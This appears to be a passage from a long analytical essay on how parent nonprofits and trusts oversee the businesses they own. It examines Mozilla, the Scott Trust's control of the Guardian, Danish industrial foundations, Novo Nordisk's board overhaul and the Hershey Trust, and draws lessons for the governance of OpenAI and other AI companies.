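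In July 2024 Mozilla added an experimental tool for measuring advertisements to Firefox and switched it on by default. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the country's data protection authority that Mozilla had not asked users first. Mozilla replied that the tool was designed to protect privacy by giving advertisers an alternative to tracking. That may well be true, but it did not justify switching the tool on without asking. Asking would have left the Corporation with many fewer participants, so commercial usefulness conflicted with users' control.

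The Foundation's leaders supported the general direction. When Surman announced a reorganisation in February 2025, he said that Mozilla needed to diversify, partly by investing in privacy-respecting advertising, according to *Mozilla announces leadership updates and next chapter*. The Foundation's board is not known to have objected to the tool or to the way Firefox introduced it. A few months before Surman's announcement, the Foundation had closed its advocacy division in its own round of layoffs, so it had fewer staff whose job was to criticise the advertising industry.

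Mozilla has a published test for such decisions, which it calls a double bottom line. Every organisation in its core portfolio must plan for and measure both mission and money. For its own products, the mission goal is that people get genuine choice and trustworthy AI, or no AI at all. The money goal is to diversify its revenue.

The test could give a part-time board something to ask about besides profit, but it has no rule for which goal comes first when the two conflict. A new advertising product that diversifies revenue automatically meets the financial goal, and "genuine choice" is vague enough that the people selling the product can usually argue that it meets the other goal too. Directors could more easily enforce a firmer rule, such as requiring Firefox to ask users before it shares any new kind of data with advertisers.

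### The 2025 terms of use

In late February 2025, about a week after Surman's announcement, Mozilla introduced the first formal terms of use for Firefox. One clause gave Mozilla a worldwide licence to use information that people typed or uploaded through the browser to help them use the web as they had indicated. Many users read this as a claim to everything they did online. They also noticed that Mozilla had removed from its website a promise that it had never sold their personal data and never would.

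Mozilla rewrote the clause within days. Under the new version, the licence covered only what users asked Firefox to do with their content, and Mozilla gained no ownership of it. Mozilla said it had removed the promise because some laws, such as California's, define a "sale" of data very broadly, and it no longer felt able to make such an absolute statement. It shared some data with partners to show advertisements and sponsored suggestions, after removing identifying details or combining many people's data.

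The licence was probably badly drafted, because a browser has to process what people type and Mozilla gained little from the broader wording. The deleted promise is more revealing, because Mozilla removed it to match what the business was already doing. If the directors wanted to keep the promise, they needed to act when the Corporation first considered sharing that data.

The Corporation's managers publicly corrected the terms after users complained, and the Foundation's board is not known to have been involved. The board may have applied pressure in private, which a sole owner can easily do. But users found the problem within hours of publication, without the directors' access to the company. Because Firefox's code and terms are public, outsiders do some of the board's monitoring. An AI company's customers can also read its terms, but they can't see how it tested a model.

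### New leaders and a new parent

Mozilla replaced most of its leadership between 2024 and 2026:

- In February 2024 Baker stepped down as the Corporation's chief executive, and Chambers took over on an interim basis.
- In April 2024 Nabiha Syed became the Foundation's executive director.
- In February 2025 Mozilla named new chairs for the boards of the Foundation, the Corporation and its AI company, and created a council of the group's top executives. Baker left the boards.
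- In December 2025 the Corporation announced its present chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, who had joined in 2024 to run Firefox.
- In June 2026 Mozilla.org received its charitable status and took over the companies.

In 2025, Surman explained the changes by saying that Mozilla faced "major headwinds" in both its finances and its impact. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* says the new nonprofit was needed because the group had grown to include an email company, an AI start-up and an investment fund, and somebody had to direct money and strategy across all of them. Neither explanation mentions weak oversight of the Corporation, but the changes did end the arrangement in which one person chaired the charity and drew a large salary from its company.

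The new structure partly separates oversight of the Corporation from charitable programmes. Mozilla.org holds the assets and gives the Foundation an annual grant, so it can in principle judge the Corporation without also running those programmes. But five people sit on both nonprofits' boards, so they will help decide both the size of the grant and how it is spent. It is too early to know whether Mozilla.org will question the Corporation more closely than the Foundation did.

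The Mozilla Foundation has always been the Corporation's only shareholder, with every power that the shareholders of an ordinary company have. The Corporation's accountability depends on how willing the Foundation is to use those powers. Mozilla's *Building a balanced portfolio* says that its shareholders are "the people of the internet", but they cannot vote out its directors.

### How far the comparison with OpenAI goes

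Mozilla, like OpenAI, came to depend heavily on one much larger partner, Google for Mozilla's income and Microsoft for OpenAI's computing power. Both also had a small charity overseeing a far larger business. The Mozilla Foundation itself spent $39.8 million in 2023, while the whole group spent $496 million, according to gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024). Each charity had a chair who was also a senior executive of the company, Baker at Mozilla and Greg Brockman at OpenAI.

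The most important difference from OpenAI is that the Foundation owned the whole Corporation, so no investor could threaten to withhold money, and no employee held shares that might lose value if the board dismissed the chief executive. In principle, this gave the Foundation's directors far more freedom than OpenAI's had in November 2023. Yet they are not known to have used it to overrule the Corporation in public, and the Corporation was still under strong commercial pressure because it depended on Google. Buying out OpenAI's investors would therefore not, by itself, free its board from commercial pressure or make its directors more assertive.

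Staff can also influence a board without owning shares. In 2014 Brendan Eich, who sat on the Foundation's board, became the Corporation's chief executive. Employees and others objected to his donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage, and he resigned less than two weeks after taking the job. OpenAI employees, who had much more money at stake, used similar pressure to bring a chief executive back.

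Mozilla is also much smaller. Its $1.4 billion in reserves is about 1% of the value of the shares that OpenAI's nonprofit held at the end of 2025. The Foundation could safely take years to replace the Corporation's leadership because people who disliked Firefox's direction could switch to another browser in a few minutes, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who had never used it.

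## How does the Scott Trust control the Guardian without running it?

The Scott Trust owns all of the company that publishes the Guardian, much as the Mozilla Foundation owned all of the Mozilla Corporation. The trust has put in writing which decisions it makes itself, which it leaves to the company's board and which belong to the editor. Its directors do their work in a handful of meetings a year, mostly for small fees.

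### From a family trust to a company

C. P. Scott edited the Guardian, then called the Manchester Guardian, for 57 years and bought it in 1907. He and his son Edward died in quick succession in 1932. His other son, John, feared that inheritance tax might force a sale, and he wanted to protect the paper's liberal outlook from future owners. In 1936 John gave up the family's financial interest and put all his shares into a trust. The deed told the trustees to run the business on the same principles as before. As of 2011, that was still the only instruction the trust gave a new editor, according to the *Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE* (2011), which the trust's then chair wrote for a public inquiry into press standards.

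A new trust replaced the first in 1948, after changes in the law put the first at risk of being taxed. John Scott gave up his right to choose the trustees, who began choosing their own successors.

In 2008 the trustees moved their shares to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, and became its directors. They explained that a non-charitable trust has a limited life, but the Scott Trust had promised to protect the Guardian for ever. *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008) reports that they also worried a future change in inheritance tax could threaten the paper's independence. The company may not pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose. It therefore has a non-distribution constraint, like a US nonprofit.

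The Scott Trust is no longer legally a trust. Trustees hold property on behalf of other people or for a purpose, but The Scott Trust Limited owns its property outright, and its directors owe their duties to the company.

The Scott Trust isn't a charity either, because English law requires a charity to have only charitable purposes, and securing the finances of one newspaper with a liberal outlook doesn't qualify. The group pays tax and does its charitable work through a separate registered charity, the Guardian Foundation, which teaches young people about news and supports journalists abroad.

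### Who decides what

Guardian Media Group (GMG) sits below the trust, runs the business and has its own board. The trust's core purpose is to secure the Guardian's finances and editorial independence in perpetuity. Its secondary purpose is to promote liberal journalism elsewhere, which the trust's directors may do only as far as it is consistent with the core purpose. The table follows the governance framework published by the Scott Trust (2025).

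| Matter | Scott Trust | GMG's board | Editor-in-chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Appoints the editor, sets the editor's salary and can dismiss them | No say over stories | Decides what to publish and warns the trust's chair of serious risks to the paper's reputation |
| Three-year plan and annual budget | Gives final approval | Questions them, then recommends them to the trust | Prepares them with the chief executive |
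| GMG's leaders | Appoints the chair and can remove any director | Appoints the chief executive, after consulting the trust's chair | Gives a view on the chief executive |
| Ordinary business | Hears regular reports | Oversees operations and approves most deals | Runs the editorial side |
| Selling a significant part of the Guardian, merging GMG or changing the business model | Must approve, by 75% of directors | Cannot go ahead alone | Votes as a director of the trust |
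| Endowment | Sets policy and decides how much GMG receives | Can ask for money | May attend meetings of the company that manages it |

The trust controls the Guardian mainly through its choice of editor. After that, as Forgan put it, its only disciplinary measure is dismissal. A director who dislikes a story has to put up with it or persuade the board to sack the editor, which leaves little room for petty interference. However, the directors have no formal response to an editor who is mediocre but not bad enough to dismiss. Forgan admitted that holding editors to account without interfering with them had been difficult, so the trust held an annual meeting at which the editor set out plans and reviewed the past year against them.

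The editor is also the only person with a vote on both boards. The two chairs attend each other's meetings but don't vote, so the trust hears about the business from several people without supervising itself. One weakness is that the editor sits on the board that sets her salary, and she helps choose its chair. The framework therefore provides for sessions without her.

It also says that a retiring editor should become the trust's chair only in extraordinary circumstances. In 2014 the trust had announced that Alan Rusbridger, editor since 1995, would become chair in 2016, but he resigned as a director in May of that year, two months after GMG announced plans to cut 250 jobs. As chair, Rusbridger would have had to judge how his successor dealt with losses left from his own time as editor.

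The trust has powers over several matters, including budgets, pay principles and risks to the paper's reputation. It still saves time, largely because GMG has its own board, whose directors question a budget before it reaches the trust. At OpenAI, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so a second review would mostly involve the same people.

### Small fees and few meetings

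The trust pays its directors, though not much. In the year to March 2025 the chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, received £68,000 and most of the others £14,000, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). Tracy Corrigan received £28,000, presumably for extra committee work. Katharine Viner received £602,000 as editor and no fee as a director. The other eleven directors together received £214,000, less than 0.1% of the group's revenue.

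A fee of £14,000 is less than a sixth of the $140,000 that several OpenAI directors received in 2024. A Scott Trust director who saw a 30% chance of losing the seat three years early over a dissenting vote would expect to lose £12,600. That might matter to a freelance writer, but it is a much weaker incentive to keep quiet than the $126,000 in the equivalent OpenAI example.

The framework calls for four to six board meetings a year and an away day, with extra meetings for big decisions. The board met eight times in the year to April 2022, during a review of the group's governance. Seven directors attended all eight meetings and Sunde missed one, according to the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2022). Viner attended six, probably the most she could, because the other two were for non-executive directors only. The directors could take independent professional advice at the group's expense,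 which would have been valuable to OpenAI's board in 2023.

If each of those eight meetings took a day and reading the papers took another, a director would have worked 16 days, or 128 hours. That is about two and a half hours a week, before any committee work. OpenAI's tax return listed three hours a week for its outside directors in 2023. If these figures are roughly right, the difference between the two boards was in what they had to do and who helped them do it.

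### Money from outside the newspaper

The trust established its endowment in mid-2008, according to the Scott Trust Endowment (2024), the company that now manages it. The fund grew much larger after March 2014, when GMG sold its 50.1% stake in the car-sales business Auto Trader for £619 million. GMG had reported £253.7 million in cash and investments the year before. After the sale, the directors also had one fewer business to understand, because professional fund managers could look after the proceeds.

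By March 2025 the endowment was worth £1,246 million. The Guardian's operating business spent £24.3 million more cash than it brought in that year, about 2% of the fund. If an investigation led an advertiser to withdraw £5 million a year, the trust could replace the money with 0.4% of its endowment each year, and the bad publicity would not reduce the value of its other investments.

The Scott Trust funds the Guardian, whereas the nonprofits that control OpenAI and Mozilla have depended on their companies for money. The trust can refuse to fund a plan it dislikes, and Guardian Media Group can't retaliate by cutting the trust's income.

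But an endowment can run down quickly. The Guardian's fell from £838 million in July 2015 to £740 million in January 2016. Market losses may explain part of the fall, but at that rate the fund would have been gone in less than four years. The job cuts followed in March. There is also the risk of slackness that Core and colleagues saw in overendowed US charities. A newspaper's managers might become complacent if they knew somebody would always cover their losses.

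After its review, the Scott Trust (2021) decided to manage the endowment more separately from GMG's finances, so that the money would be invested for the long term instead of meeting short-term needs. The endowment had been fully transferred to a separate company by March 2024. That company's board advises the trust on how GMG's requests for money would affect the fund, so the trust's directors no longer have to rely for this advice on the people who want to spend the money.

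### The sale of the Observer

GMG bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper, in 1993. The paper shared the Guardian's values and editor-in-chief, but Forgan noted in 2011 that the promise of perpetuity did not cover the Observer. In 2024 Tortoise Media, a loss-making news company founded by James Harding, offered to buy it.

The Scott Trust's directors had the final say on the deal. They included the Guardian's editor and one of its journalists, Haroon Siddique. The trust appoints its journalist director after an indicative staff vote, but Siddique could not act as the staff's delegate because the role owes its duties to the trust and must keep the trust's business confidential. Jonathan Paine, a former Rothschild banker, joined the board on 31 October, weeks before the decision. He may have helped the directors assess the deal, but he had little time to get to know either newspaper.

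Many Observer journalists feared for their futures under Tortoise. Harding promised to invest £25 million over five years, but insiders doubted it would be enough, according to Press Gazette's *Scott Trust appoints 13th member as it nears crucial Observer sale decision*. Journalists at the two papers went on strike for four days in December 2024, but the trust agreed to the sale that month.

The trust argued that the two papers faced different challenges, and that the sale to Tortoise would give the Observer new investment and its own digital presence while letting the Guardian concentrate on growing abroad. As part of the deal, the Scott Trust became one of Tortoise's largest shareholders and took a seat on its board. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to honour the trust's values in its editorial code. As a minority shareholder with one seat, the trust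 can see whether Tortoise keeps these promises, but it cannot replace the editor or the board as it could when it owned the paper.

The trust could have invested the promised £25 million itself, since it was only about 2% of the endowment, so lack of money doesn't explain the decision. The trust could reasonably reply that money is no use without a good plan, and that its purpose is to put the Guardian first. GMG's chief executive, Anna Bateson, had also warned of an urgent strategic audit and a "difficult decision" if the Observer stayed. Her warning may have been an honest forecast, but it made keeping the paper look risky, and the trust's directors probably relied on GMG for much of what they knew about the alternatives.

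The framework's 75% rule covers the sale of a significant part of the Guardian, which the Observer arguably was not. But it also covers ending any significant business activity, and publishing a national Sunday newspaper is surely one. Even when the rule applies, it requires only a large majority of the directors and gives staff and readers no vote.

The sale was completed in April 2025. GMG lost about £18 million in annual print revenue, but its total revenue rose by 2% to £282 million in the year to March 2026, according to Ponsford's *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* (2026). Revenue from the rest of the business, excluding the Observer's £18 million from the earlier year, grew by about 9%. Editorial staff fell from 913 to 865 through redundancies and transfers connected with the sale. The endowment grew to £1.35 billion.

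These results support the trust's claim that the sale would not harm the Guardian. They don't show whether the Observer is better off, which was its journalists' concern. The trust kept its promise, which never covered the Observer. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so its directors, unlike the trust, have no ranking of whose interests come first when they have to choose.

### Who enforces a trust with no beneficiaries?

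A true purpose trust controls the outdoor clothing company Patagonia. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which carry no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. The trust protects the company's purpose and has no large grant budget to defend. On paper, this separates oversight from grantmaking, which OpenAI's nonprofit combines. But the family guides both bodies, so the same people can still weigh the company's profits against its principles.

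In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misuse the property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and English courts have generally refused to uphold non-charitable ones because nobody could enforce them. Charitable trusts are the main exception, since the attorney general can act for the public. Delaware and some other US states now allow non-charitable purpose trusts by statute. The trust's founding document can name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if it doesn't. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on this kind of law.

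Organically Grown Company, an Oregon distributor of organic produce, has tried to make enforcement less dependent on its founders. In 2018 it moved to ownership by a purpose trust. Growers, employees, customers, investors and community groups have representatives on the committee that directs the trust, and a separate enforcer can act if the committee strays from the purpose. These groups deal with the company regularly and would notice different kinds of neglect. An enforcer with no staff who hears only from the trustees would know little more than a weak board.

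The Scott Trust has even less formal outside enforcement. When it became a company in 2008, its directors held all the shares, so no separate group of shareholders could sue them. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, doesn't supervise the trust either, because it isn't a charity. If all the directors agreed to neglect the Guardian's independence, journalists could strike, readers could cancel their subscriptions, and both could embarrass the board, but they would probably struggle to take the directors to court. The trust's good record therefore owes a lot to its directors' commitment and to the Guardian being a newspaper anyone can read.

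### Would a few reserved powers be enough for AI safety?

A controlling body needs less time if it keeps only a few decisions for itself and can trust other people with the rest. The Scott Trust is reasonably good evidence for this, though the Observer sale suggests that such a body still needs extra time and independent advice for major decisions. Some powers of OpenAI's nonprofit fit the same model, such as its right to approve a sale of the company or a change of mission.

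Editorial independence is unusually easy to protect this way, because the trust mostly has to leave the editor alone and stop others from interfering. If a GMG executive tried to kill a story to please an advertiser, the editor would know at once, would have every reason to object, and could appeal directly to the trust, bypassing GMG's board. The trust's directors wouldn't need to investigate the story. The principle also changes very little over time, since pressure from an advertiser would have been as easy to recognise in 1936 as it is now.

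An unsafe AI model may have no such complainant. The chief executive, the engineers and the customers may all want it released, and perhaps nobody knows that the tests missed a fault. The standard also has to change with the technology, because a review designed for chatbots may miss the dangers of agents that act on other people's computers. Each new model also needs its own review. If a company released ten important models a year and a director needed three days to review each one, the reviews alone would take 30 days, nearly twice the Scott Trust director's total estimated workload.

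An AI company could copy the trust's relationship with its editor by appointing a head of safety who can block releases and whom only the nonprofit can dismiss. The nonprofit's directors would then have one person to choose and protect, instead of dozens of test reports to judge. This would help most when executives pressured a good head of safety. It would help much less if the head of safety were overconfident or too close to the engineers, because the directors would still need enough technical knowledge to notice. The Scott Trust can judge its editor by reading the Guardian, but the nonprofit's directors could not inspect a safety team's work so easily.

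The Guardian's readers' editor may be a better model for finding out what went wrong. The trust, on the editor-in-chief's advice, appoints this person to investigate complaints about the journalism and report to the directors. In 2011 only the trust could dismiss the readers' editor, and a reader who was still unhappy could go to an external ombudsman. An AI developer's nonprofit could appoint an investigator on similar terms to take complaints from staff and outside researchers. Part-time directors would then hear about failures from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive, although often only after the AI model was in use.

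## Do companies controlled by foundations suffer for lack of profit-seeking owners?

Danish foundations control far larger businesses than the Guardian, including the drug company Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. If boards that don't answer to owners are generally weak monitors, these companies should do worse than companies whose shareholders want profits. On average they don't, although the available comparisons probably overstate their performance.

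Hansmann and Steen Thomsen estimated in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018) that foundations controlled a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of the value of its stock market. Hansmann is the legal scholar who developed the theory of contract failure, and Thomsen is an economist at Copenhagen Business School.

### How the founders arranged control

A Danish foundation of this kind usually begins when an entrepreneur, late in life, irrevocably gives it a controlling stake in a company. The founder chooses the first board, and the directors generally choose their own successors. At the Carlsberg Foundation, however, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board. The company has a separate board and its own executives. Some foundations hold shares with extra votes.

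A controlling foundation's charter typically puts the company first. The foundation that controls the paint maker Hempel, for example, must secure the company's future on a sound business basis before it gives to charity. OpenAI's mission puts a public purpose first, and the business exists to serve it.

Directors of these foundations receive a fixed fee, which averaged a little over $13,000 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample. That was about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and one foundation director in ten received nothing. Danish law forbids fees above what is normal for the work. A government authority supervises the foundations and receives their audited accounts, which must disclose deals with insiders. The authority can enforce the law and the charter, but it cannot remove directors for the company's poor performance.

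Some German founders separated the voting rights in their companies from the rights to dividends. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94% of the engineering company Bosch, but a separate industrial trust holds nearly all the votes. The people who give away Bosch's dividends therefore don't oversee its managers.

Foundation-controlled companies are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Northern Europe.

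### Similar profits, but an uneven comparison

Danish data for 1982 to 2008 show that foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on equity (profit relative to the owners' investment) as family-owned and widely held companies. Their profits also fluctuated less. Hansmann and Thomsen cite similar performance results from Germany and Sweden.

The comparison may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often acquire highly profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the data. Foundations generally refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the data. The comparison also depends on size, because smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than other companies and larger ones better.

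A high return can also mean that a company has too little money to invest. Suppose a company can put $100 million into each of two projects, one returning 12% and the other 8%, and that capital costs 6%. A company that can raise money freely does both and earns $20 million, an average return of 10%. A foundation-owned company that can afford only the first earns $12 million, a return of 12%. It looks more profitable, even though it passed up a project that would have returned more than the cost of capital.

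Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that the founders' original success explains the results, because half the foundations in their sample had held their companies for more than five decades. Bad oversight should have hurt a company's performance by then. The argument is reasonable, but companies that foundations ruined decades ago would have disappeared before the study began.

### Do they last longer?

The fullest comparison of longevity is *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which covers 394 Danish foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012.

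| Measure | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of companies alive at 30 that reach 60 | 70% | 20% |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The foundation-owned companies had an average of 817 employees and the others 38, so a simple comparison partly reflects differences in size. Most of the differences remained when the researchers compared only large companies. The differences were generally smaller between foundation-owned companies and family firms, and family firms were not significantly more likely than foundation-owned companies to close or be taken over.

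The survival figures are the hardest to interpret. Founders often set up a foundation when their company is about 30 years old, so a company that failed after ten years never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Counting only companies that reached 30 removes this problem, but founders still choose which companies to put into foundations, and those companies may have differed from the rest beforehand.

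Suppose 100 companies reach the age of 30. Fifty are strong, with an 80% chance of reaching 60, and fifty are weak, with a 20% chance. If the founders of 40 strong companies set up foundations and nobody else does, 80% of the foundation-owned companies will reach 60, compared with 30% of the rest. The foundations will appear to have more than doubled the survival rate, even though they had no effect on it. Thomsen and colleagues think this kind of selection is very likely, and they don't claim to have shown that foundations cause longevity.

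They also counted many takeovers as failures to survive. A foundation that refuses every offer improves its company's survival rate on this measure, even if a buyer would have run the business better.

The research has a financial tie to its subject. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind the study, which the original paper had not mentioned. Hansmann and Thomsen's paper is affiliated with the same project. The data come largely from official registers and company accounts, which limits bias, but independent replication would be valuable.

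The findings on managers are more informative about oversight. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) notes that researchers have treated short tenures for chief executives as a sign of short-term thinking. But long tenures can mean that a board never dismisses anyone. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers of foundation-owned companies were less likely to leave in ordinary years, after allowing for the number of managers and other differences. But after a loss, the number leaving rose by about 0.11 per company, compared with 0.03 at other companies, though the difference was less certain among large companies. The foundations seem to be patient with managers in ordinary years but willing to replace them after a loss.

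### Why some distance between boards may help

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundations' companies did better than others. They studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and gave each foundation a point for features such as having its own office, controlling several companies, sharing ownership with outside investors, or having few directors in common with the company.

An extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a substantial difference given the average of 5%. It was also associated with about 1.6 times the odds that the company would replace its chief executive, and this link was stronger where profits were low.

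The results for directors who sit on both the foundation's board and the company's are the most relevant to AI companies. Companies with at most two shared directors earned a 6.4% return on assets, compared with 3.8% for companies with more. Returns were highest with one or two shared directors and below average with none. A foundation's board may need some members who know what is happening inside the company, but not so many that they end up judging their own work.

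These are still correlations, and the causation could run the other way, because a profitable company can more easily afford a separate board and office. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundations' scores in 1998 predicted profits several years later, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. But the relationship disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company, perhaps because few foundations changed their structure. They also could not show that any single feature mattered by itself.

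Denmark's savings banks did less well under foundation control. A 1988 law let them become companies controlled by foundations, and required more than half of each foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. The legislature dropped the requirement for shared directors in 2011.

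Seventeen banks are too few to show that shared directors caused the failures, and these banks already had mediocre results before they converted. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest another reason for the failures, which is that the banks had no admired founder whose wishes the directors felt bound to carry out. But the banks still needed overseers who would restrain them while risky lending was profitable. OpenAI's nonprofit also needs directors who will restrain the company when taking risks is profitable, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

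### Novo Nordisk's owner replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation dates from 1924. It owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but holds more than 70% of the votes, through an investment company called Novo Holdings. In 2025 it used those votes to force out most of the company's board.

Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company in 2024 thanks to its weight-loss drug Wegovy. Its shares then fell by more than 40% in 2025 as the American company Eli Lilly took customers from it, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). The changes at the top took less than a year:

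- **May 2025.** The company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending board meetings as an observer.
- **August and September.** Maziar Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive and announced a reorganisation with large-scale layoffs.
- **21 October.** The company called a special shareholders' meeting. Its chair, Helge Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors said they would not stand for election.
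- **14 November.** Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair and three other new directors.
- **March 2026.** The annual meeting re-elected Sørensen.

Both sides wanted new directors but disagreed about how many and how soon. In Novo Nordisk (2025), Lund explained that the board had proposed adding selected skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. The board called the meeting after considering that the foundation held a majority of the votes. According to BioPharma Dive, Sørensen argued that the directors had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the obesity drug market, and that the delay had slowed Wegovy's growth and led to the layoffs. The foundation also thought the board had been too cautious about replacing managers, and it wanted more focus on selling directly to consumers.

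Lund's case for continuity was reasonable, because the company had just changed its chief executive and was cutting jobs. Replacing seven directors at once meant losing much of the board's knowledge. But the foundation did not want to wait until the next annual meeting in March, and it had enough votes to replace the directors sooner.

The foundation also had the knowledge to form its own view. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years. Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, already sat on Novo Nordisk's board and stayed on it. Lars Green, who became chair of Novo Holdings when Sørensen stepped down, had been finance chief of the industrial biotechnology company Novozymes and also sits on the foundation's board, according to Novo Holdings. All three could compare the company board's explanations with their own experience of the industry, and they could draw on Novo Holdings'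 professional investment organisation.

OpenAI's nonprofit had none of this support in November 2023, but it also attempted something harder, dismissing a chief executive whom employees and Microsoft wanted to keep. The Novo Nordisk Foundation backed the new chief executive and replaced the directors, and no employees threatened to leave with them. Investors who disliked the change could sell their shares but could not take the company's drugs and scientists to a competitor.

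Some investors were uneasy. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained from voting on the new directors without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). A natural worry is that Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company it oversees, so if his strategy fails, the foundation's directors will have to judge their own chair. The foundation said he would serve for only two or three years, partly to find a successor.

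Novo Nordisk did better than expected in 2026. Net profit for the first nine months rose 14% to 86.3 billion kroner (Europa Press, *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales*, 2026). In November the company forecast that adjusted sales and operating profit for the year would change by between -2% and 2%, after earlier warning of declines of up to 6%. The shares rose 4.5% as a result (Morningstar, *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues*, 2026).

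It is too early to credit the new board with the improvement, much of which came from a pill version of Wegovy that Novo Nordisk developed under the old directors. Adjusted operating profit rose by 27% in the third quarter at constant exchange rates, but the unadjusted figure fell by 9% because the company wrote down 8.7 billion kroner of assets, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. The episode is much better evidence that a foundation can act quickly than that this one chose the right strategy.

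### Well-paid trustees at Hershey

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania controls the chocolate company and funds a boarding school for children in need. In 2016 it had about $12 billion and held 30% of the company's shares but 81% of the votes, according to *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016).

In July 2002 the trustees said they were considering selling the company so that the school's wealth would depend less on one business. Residents and employees protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order against the sale. The trustees abandoned the plan that September.

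The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later studied Hershey's share price, which rose by about a quarter when the trust announced the possible sale and fell after the plan collapsed. They concluded that the trust's control was costing shareholders a great deal. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one episode at one company, and that Hershey's shares outperformed its industry and the wider market over the surrounding four years. Both findings can be true, because a company that outperforms the market may still be worth more to a buyer.

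The later disputes were about the trustees' own conduct. The attorney general's office settled with the trust in 2003 to limit self-dealing. In 2011 Robert Reese, a former board member, accused the board of financial irregularities. He withdrew the charges, but the state continued its investigation, which covered board pay and the purchase of a golf course with the school's money. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* reports that the resulting settlement imposed no penalties. The trust said the state had confirmed that the board did nothing wrong.

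That settlement, in May 2013, set an annual retainer of $30,000, plus $10,000 for the chair and $5,000 for the head of each committee. Directors also received $4,500 for each day on which the board met for more than four hours, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2013) reported. A director who attended 12 such days would earn $84,000. The settlement also limited service on several paying boards within the Hershey organisation. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general who had chaired the charity, had sat on three.

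By 2016 the state was investigating again. JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement* (2016) attributes the new investigation to concerns about whether Hershey was complying with the 2013 agreement. The settlement of 29 July 2016 limited trustees to ten years in office and $110,000 a year in pay, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). Three trustees had to leave by the end of 2016, and half the board by the end of 2017. The agreement also set rules on conflicts of interest and expenses.

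The state was an imperfect supervisor. Attorney General Kathleen Kane was under indictment when her office announced the deal, and she resigned after a criminal conviction. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016) reported complaints that questionable spending had continued after both earlier settlements.

Hershey shows that good pay does not guarantee good trustees, and it suggests that trustees can end up fighting over pay, among other things. The 2016 pay limit equals roughly $144,000 in 2024 prices, about what several OpenAI directors received that year. High fees were only part of the problem, because the trustees also chose their successors, could stay for many years, and controlled far more money than one school needed.

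### What helps a foundation act

Directors' pay is a weak predictor of a foundation's effectiveness. Danish foundation directors earned modest fees on average, and some were volunteers, yet the companies their foundations controlled did about as well as other companies. This is good evidence that a part-time board with little or no pay can oversee an ordinary business, at least when the company has a capable board and managers of its own.

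The evidence on staff is less clear than the Novo case suggests. About a third of the foundations in Hansmann and Thomsen's study had their own full-time chief executive, and those foundations' companies were less profitable after allowing for other differences, possibly because a full-time chief executive becomes attached to the company and defends it to the foundation's board. Staff may help more if they are used to comparing companies, as staff at an investment firm like Novo Holdings are.

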